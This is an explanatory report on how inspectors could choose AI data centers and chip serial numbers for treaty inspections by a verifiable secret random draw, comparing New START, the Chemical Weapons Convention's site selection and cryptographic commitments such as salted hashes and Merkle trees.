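# Choosing AI Data Centers and Chips for Inspection by Verifiable Secret Random Draw

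## What a verifiable secret draw has to achieve

Companies train and run the largest AI systems in data centers that hold thousands of specialized processors, or AI chips. The chips are expensive, few firms can make them, and each has a serial number, so several researchers have proposed that states limit or supervise AI development by tracking the chips. Each state would declare where its AI data centers are and which chips they hold, and inspectors would check these declarations on site. They cannot visit every data center or read every serial number, so they would check a sample. Choosing that sample is difficult because the two sides distrust each other. The inspected state must not learn the choice in time to prepare, but it must be able to confirm afterwards that nobody rigged the choice against it.

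No international AI agreement with such inspections is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) placed the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) still described such agreements as a future possibility. The closest existing practice is a national one in the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls and can send officials to check whether exported chips are where the buyer promised to keep them.

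### Two draws and the parties to them

The inspectorate carries out inspections and may be another state's team or an international agency. "The inspected state" means the state whose sites and chips the inspectorate checks, together with the operators under its authority. A third group, made up of other members of the agreement and perhaps the public, was not present and has to decide later whether to believe the result.

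A draw is one run of the procedure that turns a random number into a choice from a declared list. Inspections of data centers need two draws. The first picks a site from the list of declared data centers. The second picks chips from the list of serial numbers at that site, and inspectors then look for those chips in the racks.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, shows what the lists might contain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that states register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-center chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would record the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.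 A draw can only test what is on such a register. Finding data centers that a state never declared requires intelligence services and monitoring of the chip supply chain.

### What a random sample buys

Suppose a site lists 10,000 chips and 2 percent of them, 200 chips, are missing because the operator has moved them to an undeclared building. If inspectors draw one serial number at random, the chance that the chip is in its place is 0.98. If they draw 150, the chance that all 150 are in place is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, a little under 0.05. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

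1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

The formula treats the draws as independent. Inspectors would not draw the same chip twice, which raises the figure slightly, to about 96 percent on a list of only 1,000 chips. The length of a long list hardly matters, so 150 chips do about as well on a list of 100,000 as on one of 10,000. The number of chips needed depends mainly on the share missing, m, and the desired probability of finding at least one gap, p. It is about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m). That is 228 chips for 99 percent confidence in the same example, and 299 chips for 95 percent confidence if only 1 percent is missing.

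All of this depends on the operator not knowing which chips will be inspected. An operator that knows the 150 serial numbers in advance can see which ones belong to missing chips, three on average, and bring those chips back for the inspection. The chance of detection then falls from 95 percent to zero.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and detailed proposal for monitoring AI chips, applied the same reasoning to a different target: chips that had taken part in a forbidden training run. Each chip would save occasional records of its work, and inspectors would need to examine at least one chip that held an incriminating record. The number of chips s to sample in each monitoring period is

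s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm / T.

Here H is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, a is the number one chip performs in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the state owns. The run must therefore occupy a share H / aTC of the state's chips. The factor (1 − e^(−f·Tm)) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one record in a monitoring period of Tm days, if it saves f records a day on average. The product of this share and this factor replaces the 2 percent above.

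The number of inspections needed falls steeply as the training run gets larger. For a state with 100,000 H100s and a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days, Shavit estimates about 24,300 chip inspections a year for a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a run would occupy about 120 of the 100,000 chips for a month. A run roughly thirty times larger needs about 770 inspections a year. Shavit also estimated the staff needed worldwide to look for runs of that larger size among ten million faster chips. This would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed 280 inspectors in 2021. These figures are rough, and they hold only if the operator cannot predict which chips will be drawn.

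Cheating is usually more likely to escape the draw of sites than the check of chips within a site. If a state cheats at two of its 40 declared sites and inspectors can visit four, the chance that at least one visit lands on a cheating site is 19 percent. It falls to about 18 percent when the 150-chip check must also succeed. Four independent rounds in a year raise it to a little over half, if the cheating stays unchanged. A leak of the destinations would eliminate this chance of detection.

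### Four requirements

A draw that both sides can accept has to meet four requirements:

1. The inspected state cannot predict the result before a stated moment.
2. Neither side can steer the result. The state cannot push the draw away from a site it wants to hide, and the inspectorate cannot push it toward a site that interests it for other reasons, such as a military laboratory.
3. Others can check the result later. For this they need a transcript, the full record of commitments, inputs, times and openings from which they can recompute the draw.
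4. Nobody can quietly discard an unwelcome draw. Every draw that someone starts leaves a trace, including one that breaks off halfway.

The example of the 200 missing chips shows why the fourth requirement matters. An honest draw of 150 chips gives the operator a 5 percent chance of escape. Suppose the operator can see the result, claim a power failure and get a new draw, a tactic cryptographers call selective abort. Its chance of getting at least one sample with none of the missing chips is then 39 percent over ten draws and 63 percent over twenty.

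Grinding breaks the second requirement in a similar way. A party that contributes a number to the draw tries many candidates in private and submits the one whose result it likes best. A computer can try a hundred candidates in an instant, which would give the operator a more than 99 percent chance of finding one that produces a harmless sample. An inspectorate could also grind until the draw fell on the laboratory, making a deliberate choice look random.

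Each requirement is easy to meet alone. If an inspector picks a site in private, the choice stays secret, but the state can't tell whether it was random. A televised lottery lets everyone see that the pick was fair, but it also reveals the site to the operator, who could then move chips before inspectors arrive.

### Why the site stays secret and the chips need not

The two draws differ in how much time passes between the result and the check. After a site draw, the inspectors still have to travel. Scher and colleagues suggest, as a possible standard, that teams be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international service, not counting the flight into the country. An operator with half a day's warning could bring in chips from another building, or fill the racks with dummies, as people linked to the server maker Super Micro allegedly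 did before a US inspection. The stated moment for a site draw is therefore when the inspectors arrive at the gate, or as close to that as is practical.

Once inspectors are in the building, they hold a frozen list of the serial numbers on the premises, which the operator can no longer change. Knowing which serial number was drawn then helps the operator only if it can get that chip into the rack before an inspector walks over. Both sides can watch the chip draw in the open, which makes the second and third requirements much easier to meet. But inspectors must watch the doors, and the result must remain unpredictable until the list is frozen, because an operator who knew the numbers the evening before would prepare those racks.

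Some schemes fall between the two cases. Avellar and Grunewald discuss random return requests, in which a chip's owner receives its serial number and has to ship that chip to a US embassy or similar office, for example within 24 to 48 hours. The owner learns the result well before the check, so a tight deadline takes the place of secrecy by leaving little time to fetch the chip from a forbidden country. The finding is weaker, because a chip that arrives on time was probably in the right country but may have been in the wrong building.

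### The cryptographic tools

A handful of standard tools allow a party to fix a choice now and reveal it later.

A hash function is a public function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Everyone who hashes the same data gets the same fingerprint, and even the smallest change to the data produces an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly work back from a fingerprint to unknown data, or find two inputs with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

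That last property creates a problem when there are few possible inputs. If an inspectorate published the hash of "Site 17" and the state had 40 sites, the state could hash all 40 names and see which one matched. To prevent this, the inspectorate can add a salt, a long random string, to the name before hashing. The state would then have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if the salt has, for example, 256 random bits. Serial numbers also need salts, because manufacturers tend to issue them in sequences that a computer can run through.

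A salted hash can serve as a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. On Monday the inspectorate publishes the hash of "Site 17" combined with a salt. On Thursday its team arrives at Site 17 and hands over the name and the salt, and the state hashes the two and compares the result with Monday's value. The state learned nothing about the choice on Monday, and the inspectorate could not have switched to Site 23 on Wednesday. A commitment that its author never opens also stays on the public record, which helps with the fourth requirement. The state can conclude that the choice was final by Monday, but not that the inspectorate made it at random.

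The seed is the random number from which anyone can compute the draw. With 40 sites numbered 0 to 39 and a seed of 7,305, a simple rule is to divide the seed by 40 and take the remainder, which selects site 25. Real seeds are far longer than four digits. To draw many chips from one seed, a computer can hash the seed together with 1, then with 2, and so on, and convert each result into a position on the list. Once the rule and the list are fixed, the seed alone determines the result, so checking who could have rigged the draw means checking who could have influenced the seed, who knew it, and when they learned it.

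The list of chips must also be locked before the draw, but an operator may not want to publish 100,000 serial numbers. A Merkle tree reduces a long list to a single value. Take four chips, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each serial number with its own salt, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two values into one, the root, which is all it publishes. To prove later that C was on the list, the operator reveals C's serial number and salt, the hash for D and the joint hash for A and B. Inspectors use these to recompute the root and check that it matches the published one. They learn nothing about the other three serial numbers, and the operator cannot add a fifth chip without changing the root. For a list of 100,000 chips, the proof for one chip needs only 17 such hashes.

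### What AI verification proposals say about the draw

Some of these tools already appear in the literature on AI verification, though for other purposes. In Shavit's design, each chip would store hashes of the model it was training, and the developer could commit to its training data before the run began, so that it could not invent a harmless history afterwards. The chips would have to save their records at random times, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in a fake model just before each save. Shavit also proposes inspecting a "sufficient random sample" of chips from a directory of owners, and works out how large it must be. The inspecting party, which he calls the Verifier, chooses the chips, but he does not say how, or how the developer could confirm that the choice was random.

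Later proposals leave the same gap. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge physical inspection to be technically feasible already, but secure location reporting by the chips themselves to be at least two years away. Their low-tech scheme consists of a registry and visits to confirm the presence of "a random sample of the expected chips", but they give no procedure for drawing the sample. In the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the articles on consolidating chips, monitoring their production and verifying their use provide for registers, cameras and on-site inspectors, but not for a random draw. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs, but none consists of physical checks of randomly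 chosen chips.

Avellar and Grunewald call for random selection more often than any of the others. They want random samples when auditors trace export documents, when inspectors read serial numbers on site and when staff walk through a data center with a camera. For return requests, BIS or accredited auditors would "generate a random list" of serial numbers, but Avellar and Grunewald don't say how. This omission is tolerable in export enforcement, where the regulator mainly needs to convince itself that its sample was random, but serious between rival states, because the inspected state would have to take the other side's word for it.

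## Letting the inspecting party choose

The simplest method needs no cryptography. The inspectorate privately chooses a site and names it as late as possible. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that states could adapt nuclear inspectors' methods to AI chips.

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, left the choice of site entirely to the inspecting state. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires an international agency to choose chemical plants at random, but the agency runs the draw on its own computers.

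### New START: naming the site late

New START limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side gave the other a database of its missile, submarine and bomber bases. Each side could then make up to ten visits a year to the other's bases, and up to eight more to places such as storage and repair facilities. Visits to bases followed a fixed timetable, which the US government explained to the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

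| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The inspecting state announces that a team is coming | At least 32 hours before the team lands |
| The team leader names the site in writing | Within 4 hours of landing |
| The inspected state freezes movement at the site | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming it |
| The inspected state brings the team to the site | Within 24 hours of the time set for naming it |
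| Escorts brief the team and hand over the base's figures | Up to 1 hour |
| The team leader names the missile or bombers to examine | When the briefing ends |
| The team inspects | Up to 30 hours at an air base; at other bases, as long as the warhead count takes, plus up to 24 hours for the rest |

The announcement did not say where the team was going, but it narrowed the possibilities, because each country had two airports of entry and each base was assigned to one of them. The inspected state learned the site up to a day before the inspectors arrived. The negotiators allowed 24 hours for the journey so that teams could travel safely and would miss fewer deadlines because of bad weather.

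The freeze compensated for this warning. Within an hour, the base had to stop moving missiles and anything large enough to contain one, keep silo doors closed, and stop work on warheads. If too many weapons were away, such as more than half of a base's land-based missiles, the team leader could inspect the base anyway, name another site served by the same airport, or go home without using up one of the ten visits.

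At the base, the team leader made a second choice. The escorts first stated in writing how many warheads each missile carried. The team leader then named one missile, and the inspectors counted its warheads. The state therefore had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would check. At an air base, the inspectors could pick up to three bombers.

The treaty had an equivalent of chip serial numbers. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each state put a permanent unique identifier on every missile and heavy bomber and gave the other side the list. Inspectors could read the identifiers on the weapons they had picked and on every missile at the site that was not in a launcher. The annex also let a team go straight from one site to the next, so the inspected state got no warning from a new landing. The team had to announce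 at the start that it planned a second inspection, but it could wait to name the second site until it was finishing its paperwork at the first.

These time limits would not work as well for data centers. A missile is hard to move unseen, and both countries watched each other's bases by satellite. An AI chip fits in a backpack, so a freeze on moving anything large enough to hold one would have to cover every bag and car leaving the building, and satellites would not detect a breach. A day's warning would therefore help a data center operator much more than a missile base commander. The 12 hours that Scher and colleagues suggest for reaching a cluster would shorten the warning but not remove it.

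The inspecting state did not have to choose at random or explain its choice. START I, the treaty's predecessor, provided for random selection after a state dispersed its mobile missiles for an exercise, but the inspecting state still made the selection itself. The state that dispersed the missiles had to account for them once they were back at their bases. According to an analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, up to 40 percent of the bases involved "may be selected at random by the inspecting Party".

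Russia suspended New START in February 2023 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia, 2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the numerical limits for one more year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In November 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that is still far from a new inspection regime.

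### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a draw that only the agency sees

The Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects plants that make the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also inspects "other chemical production facilities", which make organic chemicals that are not listed. The convention requires the Secretariat to "randomly select plant sites for inspection through appropriate mechanisms". In 2015 it could choose among 4,278 of these sites and had a budget for 169 inspections, or about one site in 25, according to a presentation by two of its officials (Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*).

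The draw is weighted, so some sites are more likely to be picked than others. When inspections of these plants began in 2000, the Secretariat picked a state, with equal chances for all, and then a site within it. Since 2008 it has picked sites in one step. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) fully describes the method used since 2012.

Each site first receives a relevance score:

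A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A.

N is the number of plants at the site that make such chemicals. M depends on how much the site produces and is highest, at 3, for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. If inspectors have visited in the past ten years, A is the number of years since the visit divided by ten. Otherwise, A is 1. A site with one small plant can score 1. A site with four plants, output of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, a phosphorus product and the highest product type scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176. The older score, A14, had the same form. The Secretariat changed only the values of G, using what inspectors had found on site.

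The Secretariat then sorts the sites into four pools. It ranks each state's uninspected sites by score and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in pool B and the bottom third in pool C. Pool D holds the sites already inspected. The Secretariat sets aside some inspections for pool D (20 percent in 2015) and allots 85 percent of the rest to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C.

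Within a pool, a site's chance of coming up in a single pick is

½ × [(1 + √n/2) / (n × K₁) + (1 + √S/2) × a / (S × K₂)].

Here a is the site's score, n is the number of sites its state has in the pool, and S is the sum of those sites' scores. K₁ and K₂ are the sums of 1 + √n/2 and 1 + √S/2 over all states, so that the chances sum to one. The first half of the formula spreads inspections among states and treats all of a state's sites alike. The second half favors sites with high scores. The square roots keep states with many sites from receiving nearly all the inspections.

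Two caps then limit the selections. Inspectors may visit a site at most twice a year. A state may receive at most 20 inspections a year, or 3 plus 5 percent of its declared sites if that is lower. The counts of inspections and declared sites both include some plants that make listed chemicals. When a state reaches its cap, the remaining inspections go to other states in the order of selection.

The OPCW has called the method an interim measure from the start. Under the convention, proposals from member states should also influence the choice, but states have not agreed how, and the method leaves these proposals out.

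#### Who runs the program, and what states see

According to Gulay and Forman's presentation, the Secretariat checks the declarations, runs several rounds of simulated selections and looks at how the results are spread across pools and regions. It corrects the data if necessary and then freezes them. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, then runs the program and passes the official result to the branch that plans the inspections. Gulay and Forman mention no published seed, no outside observer and no way for a state to recompute the result.

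The simulations are a sensible way to catch errors, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell a test from a draw. If the first official run picked an awkward site, someone could call it a simulation and run the program again, and the states would see nothing unusual. There is no sign that this has happened, but the procedure in the presentation would not reveal it, so it does not meet the requirement that every draw leave a trace.

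The Secretariat also has to keep the result secret for a long time, which increases the risk of a leak. It drew the sites for the 2022 inspections on 5 November 2021, so a plant inspected in December 2022 had been on an internal list for 13 months. Some sites waited longer during the pandemic, when inspectors carried out only 55 of the 169 inspections planned for 2020 and the Secretariat moved uninspected sites into the next year's plan.

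Member states receive an annual report with summary charts. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) compares the number of inspections in 2022 with the number of sites in each state, and breaks the inspections down by region and by whether the site's score was low, medium or high. States with 105 to 160 sites were due between two and nine inspections each. This spread can arise by chance, but a state with nine cannot tell from the chart whether it was unlucky or someone had singled it out. Statistical tests can be used to check for bias over many draws, but they cannot show whether a single draw was biased.

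#### A score that hardly mattered

The same report found, surprisingly, that the relevance score had no significant effect on which sites the program selected within each pool. In the 2022 plan, sites scoring below 10 made up 14 percent of pool A but 25 percent of the sites chosen from it. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 37 percent of the pool and 42 percent of those chosen. The previous edition, the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022), reached the same conclusion from the 2021 plan.

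The formula suggests why. Suppose one state has a single site in pool A, with a score of 3, and another has 100 sites, each with a score of 100. In the half of the formula that spreads inspections among states, the lone site gets 1.5 points and each of the hundred gets 0.06. In the half that rewards relevance, the lone site gets 1.87 points and each of the hundred gets 0.51. The lone site is therefore at least three times as likely to be drawn as any one of the hundred, despite its much lower score. A higher score raises a site's chance compared with others in the same state, but this advantage largely disappears across the whole pool.

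Sorting sites into pools shifted inspections toward high-scoring sites, which were 22 percent of all sites open to inspection but received 40 percent of the inspections planned for 2022.

A proof that the Director-General had run the program honestly would not have revealed the score's weak effect, because the program followed its published rule. Finding that effect took data on the selections from all the states. A verifiable draw can show that a result follows from the agreed rule, but states still have to check that the rule does what they wanted.

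### The case for choosing in private

Letting the inspectorate choose in private keeps the selection secret better than any other method. The inspectorate publishes nothing in advance, not even a commitment, and a few people can choose the site after the team has landed. Nobody needs to exchange messages with the inspected state or trust software.

Choosing the sites also lets inspectors act on what they know. In the earlier example, a state cheats at two of its 40 sites, and four random visits have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Suppose satellite images and customs records narrow the search to ten suspicious sites that include both cheating sites. Four random visits among those ten have a 67 percent chance. If an informant names the right building, one visit is enough, and because the inspectorate never explains its choices, the visit need not expose the informant.

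This advantage depends on good intelligence. A state that knows what looks suspicious from above can cheat at a site that looks ordinary, and inspectors who visit only the ten suspicious sites will never find the cheating. Inspectors may also have habits, such as avoiding remote sites or returning to places where they found something before, and an inspected state can study years of visits for such patterns. An inspectorate can make some of its choices unpredictable by rolling dice in private, but the inspected state cannot tell whether anyone rolled the dice.

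### When the missing proof matters

If inspectors return to the same military laboratory three times in two years, the inspected state may suspect that they want to gather intelligence or disrupt the work. Other governments may suspect that the inspectorate is sparing a friendly state. Even an honest inspectorate has no evidence to offer in its defense, and a government that wants to turn inspectors away gains an excuse.

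New START needed no proof of random selection because neither side claimed to choose at random, and only the inspecting state had to be satisfied with its choice. Each side had the same number of visits and could inspect the same base at most twice a year, so harassing one base used up visits that the inspecting state might need elsewhere. Baker counts New START among the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control and finds that these have had no known major failures. Two states with similar numbers of data centers could adopt the same arrangement for AI if each accepted that the other would visit whatever interested it most.

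The Chemical Weapons Convention promises a random choice, but the OPCW has run its draw for more than two decades without giving states a way to recompute it. The complaint recorded in its 2023 report was about how often inspectors returned to some plants, and the Secretariat had responded in 2019 by making early repeat visits less likely. This record is reassuring, but it does not carry over easily to AI. Most of these plants are ordinary factories, where inspectors seldom come near a state's most valuable secrets. A data center that trains a leading AI model may well hold some of those secrets, so its government has more reason to ask why inspectors came.

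Proof also matters when inspections are one-sided. A state with many data centers might face inspectors from an agency whose other members have almost none. It could not respond to a suspicious visit with an inspection of its own, an option that helped restrain both sides under New START.

Third parties need a verifiable random draw most. Suppose an inspectorate checks 150 chips, finds all of them and reports with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent are missing. The inspectorate knows how it picked the chips, so it can judge that figure, but everyone else has to assume that the sample was random. If the inspectorate and the operator colluded, they could choose 150 chips they knew were in place and issue the same report.

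An agreement can use verifiable draws and still let the inspectorate choose some sites privately. For instance, it could allow six visits a year to sites picked by draw and four to any sites the inspectorate chooses. The inspectorate would have to record which kind of visit it was making before anyone knew the result of the draw. Otherwise, if it disliked the site drawn, it could go elsewhere and call the visit one of its free choices.

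## Fixing the lists of sites and chips before the draw

The inspected state writes the list that inspectors draw from. If it can still change the list after learning the seed, it can decide the result, even if the seed is random. The list must therefore be final before the seed exists.

### How a state could exploit a known seed

In the earlier example, a seed of 7,305 and a list of 40 sites selected site 25. A state that is hiding something there can avoid the inspection by swapping that entry with another once it knows the seed. If the agreement fixes the order of the entries, the state can still change their number. Adding one small server room brings the list to 41 entries, and the same seed then selects site 7. Removing one site from the original list makes it select site 12. Either change could pass for a routine correction.

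A list of chips gives an operator more room to cheat. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 listed chips are missing and inspectors will check 150. If the operator knows the seed and can choose the order of the list, it can work out which 150 positions will be drawn and fill them with chips that are in the racks. If the list has to follow the order of the serial numbers, the operator can still grind by changing which chips are listed. It leaves out one chip, claiming that it is away for repair, and recomputes the draw. The shorter list produces an entirely different sample. If that sample still contains a missing chip, the operator puts the chip it left out back on the list and leaves out another. It needs about 20 attempts on average to get a sample with no missing chips, and it can try leaving out any of the 9,800 chips it has.

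The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, deals with the same problem every year when it draws ten members of a nominating committee from around 100 volunteers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes how to do this so that anyone can check the result. The organizers publish a numbered list of volunteers and the exact algorithm, and name the future lotteries that will supply the random numbers. After that the numbering must stay "IMMUTABLE", because adding or deleting one name can change every selection. Eastlake adds that changing a published list looks bad even if nobody knows the random numbers yet. In a draft update under the same title, Eastlake (2023) set a deadline after which nobody can join the list.

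If a volunteer turns out to be ineligible, the name stays on the list, and if the draw selects it, the organizers skip it and draw another. This rule would need to change for chips. The IETF's own staff check who is eligible, but the operator itself would report that a chip had gone for repair. If it could report this after the draw, it could excuse every missing chip. Before the list closes, the operator should therefore have to mark absent chips and state where they are.

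### Building the commitment

How much cryptography the list needs depends on who may read it. The inspectorate already knows the declared sites, so both sides can simply sign the same numbered copy before the draw. An operator that wants to keep its serial numbers private can commit to them in six steps:

1. Sort the entries by a public rule, such as ascending serial number, so that the operator has no choice about the order. The rule must also settle spelling, because "AB-017" and "ab017" have different hashes. Eastlake suggests removing spaces and punctuation and capitalizing every letter when random inputs contain text, and the same would work for serial numbers.
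2. Give every chip exactly one entry.
3. Add a new salt to each entry and hash the two together.
4. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. For 100,000 chips, the 17 hashes in each proof correspond to 17 levels of branching, which have room for 131,072 entries. The operator fills the unused places with a fixed value that means "empty".
5. Sign and publish the root and the number of entries before a stated closing time. The draw needs the number, and the root does not reveal it.
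6. Publish a new signed root whenever the list changes, and include the hash of the previous one. The draw uses the last root published before the closing time.

A 2025 IETF standard on revealing selected parts of signed documents requires a new salt for every item and recommends that each salt have at least 128 random bits. If the whole list shared one salt, opening a single entry would let anyone guess the others. The standard also recommends adding decoys when the number of entries is sensitive. A draw can include decoys, but inspectors would have to keep drawing until they had 150 real chips.

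The 17 hashes also prove an entry's position in the list, so an operator cannot substitute entry 4,000 for entry 7,000 if the draw selected entry 7,000. The proofs for 150 chips total about 80 kilobytes.

The last two steps prevent an operator from keeping several lists, publishing their roots in different places, and later pointing to the one that suits it. If every root includes the hash of the one before, two signed roots with the same predecessor are evidence of cheating. Somebody other than the operator has to record when each root appeared. The agreement must also cover what happens if the operator refuses to open an entry or claims to have lost the salt. The safest rule is to treat that chip as missing, since otherwise the operator could hide it by claiming a computer failure.

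### Declarations that open piece by piece

Researchers developed commitments of this kind for nuclear disarmament. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, proposed that states commit early to secret records of their warheads and later open selected entries for inspectors. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites, but for North Korea that meant handing over a list of targets in case the talks failed. North Korea would instead commit to the whole declaration at the start by publishing only a Merkle root, then open the entries one at a time as negotiations advanced.

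Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over North Korea. Each point has its own leaf in the tree, which commits North Korea either to a description of the site there or to the claim that there is none. They expect 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves record no site, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. The outer layer of a description gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with the hash of an inner layer. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium, and North Korea could keep that layer secret until just before an inspection.

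The outer layer also contains a random number from the inspectors, so North Korea must have computed the commitment after receiving that number and no later than the commitment's publication date. For regular updates, Philippe and colleagues propose the chain of signed roots in step 6.

The grid works poorly for random draws, although it suits questions about a particular place. If there are 150 sites, only about one leaf in 1,000 contains one. North Korea could open leaves in random order until a site appeared, but each draw would reveal to the United States roughly 1,000 places where North Korea had declared nothing. A mile-wide grid would also put two neighboring data centers on the same leaf. A numbered list of sites is simpler for AI inspections. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, although North Korea might prefer to choose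 the order and begin with its less sensitive sites.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a way to track individual warheads. Whenever a warhead moves or undergoes maintenance, its owner records the time, place, operation and other details. The owner salts and hashes each detail separately, combines the hashes in a small Merkle tree and sends the root to the other side. Each record includes the previous root for the same warhead, so the owner cannot rewrite the warhead's history later. At agreed intervals, the other side picks some of the records and asks to see certain details, such as location.

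With each root, the owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that proves the new record follows from the previous one under the treaty's rules without revealing the hidden information. For example, it can prove that dismantlement took place at an approved facility. Perry and Zhukov's prototype took about 37 minutes on a rented computer to prepare each proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. At 10,000 updates a day, the rate they use to estimate storage needs, a state would need about 260 such computers running around the clock. A nuclear power could afford that, and they note that newer hash functions would reduce the work considerably.

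Two details of their protocol would be useful for chip lists. The owner computes all its salts from one secret key, so an operator would not have to store 100,000 of them. However, a thief with the key could read the whole list. Perry and Zhukov also hash everything with both an American and a Russian function and publish the two results side by side. The owner could then change an entry only if both functions failed. Secrecy does not improve, because a weakness in either function could reveal the entry. Philippe and colleagues mention more elaborate combinations that keep entries both secret and unchangeable as long as one function is sound.

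The protocol deliberately hides how many warheads exist, so the other side cannot give every warhead an equal chance of being picked. The other side can pick a record at random, but frequently moved warheads have more records and are more likely to be picked. An agreement on AI chips would need a separate list with one entry for each chip.

### A worked example with missile silos

*Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the most complete example of a committed list followed by a public draw. In it, a hypothetical state promises, without any treaty, to keep missiles in no more than 100 of its 300 silos. Twice a year, the state shows that one randomly chosen silo is empty.

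The state first publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos. It then makes a secret list of 200 empty ones, adds a random ten-digit salt to each name, and publishes the SHA-256 hash of each entry. In the example, the state takes a random number from a public service run by the University of Chile at 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025, the day before the demonstration. The remainder from dividing the first 32 bits by 200 selects entry 142, and the next 32 bits select entry 138.

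The state reveals both entries. Entry 138 is "Silo D-96" with the salt 8096460246, and entry 142 is "Silo E-15" with the salt 5294817063. Anyone can hash these and compare the results with the published values. Under a rule set in advance, an even random number selects the lower-numbered entry. The number is even, so the state has to show that D-96 is empty. It could leave the silo open for satellites to photograph, or stream the opening live.

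Suppose the state has secretly loaded 150 silos. That leaves only 150 empty, so 50 of its 200 entries must be false. If those 50 entries refer to loaded silos, each demonstration has a 25 percent chance of picking one, and four demonstrations have a 68 percent chance of picking at least one. That would be a strong deterrent, but the example has several weaknesses.

#### Short hashes and short salts

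The published hashes have only eight of the 64 characters that SHA-256 produces. Patton and Podvig's appendix says that the values are "truncated here to eight characters", perhaps only to fit them on the page. It also gives the full length as 32 bits instead of 256. If a state published eight-character values, they would not bind it to the data it had hashed.

An eight-character hash has about 4.3 billion possible values, while a silo's name can be combined with ten billion different salts. For any silo the state would rather show, it has about a 90 percent chance of finding a salt that reproduces the published hash. With a few empty silos to try, it will almost always succeed. A fast gaming graphics card computes about 27 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can try every salt for one silo in less than half a second. The state could load nearly all its silos, wait for the draw, and then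 "open" entry 138 as one of the few it had left empty. The IETF standard calls hashes of this length "unfit for security applications".

Publishing all 64 characters solves this problem but exposes the secret list. An observer can combine each of the 300 public names with each of the ten billion salts. The same card would need about two minutes to try all three trillion combinations and find all 200 entries. The attack needs no special hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*, a gaming card outperformed two leading AI chips in tests that included SHA-256. The short hashes happen to prevent this attack, because about 700 combinations match each one and the observer cannot tell which is right.

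The state therefore needs full hashes and longer salts. A salt of 128 random bits, or about 39 decimal digits, has too many possible values for any computer to search.

#### Duplicate entries

Even with better hashes, a state can enter the same silo twice. It can leave out 50 loaded silos and list 50 empty ones twice, using a new salt each time. The hashes all look different and every silo on the list is empty, so the state passes every demonstration.

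Patton and Podvig open two entries to guard against this, since two entries with the same name would expose the state. They concede that the chance of drawing such a pair is small. There are 50 matching pairs among 19,900 possible ones, so a draw exposes one about 0.25 percent of the time. The two random numbers are twice as likely to select the same entry, in which case the state opens only that entry and the draw can't reveal a duplicate.

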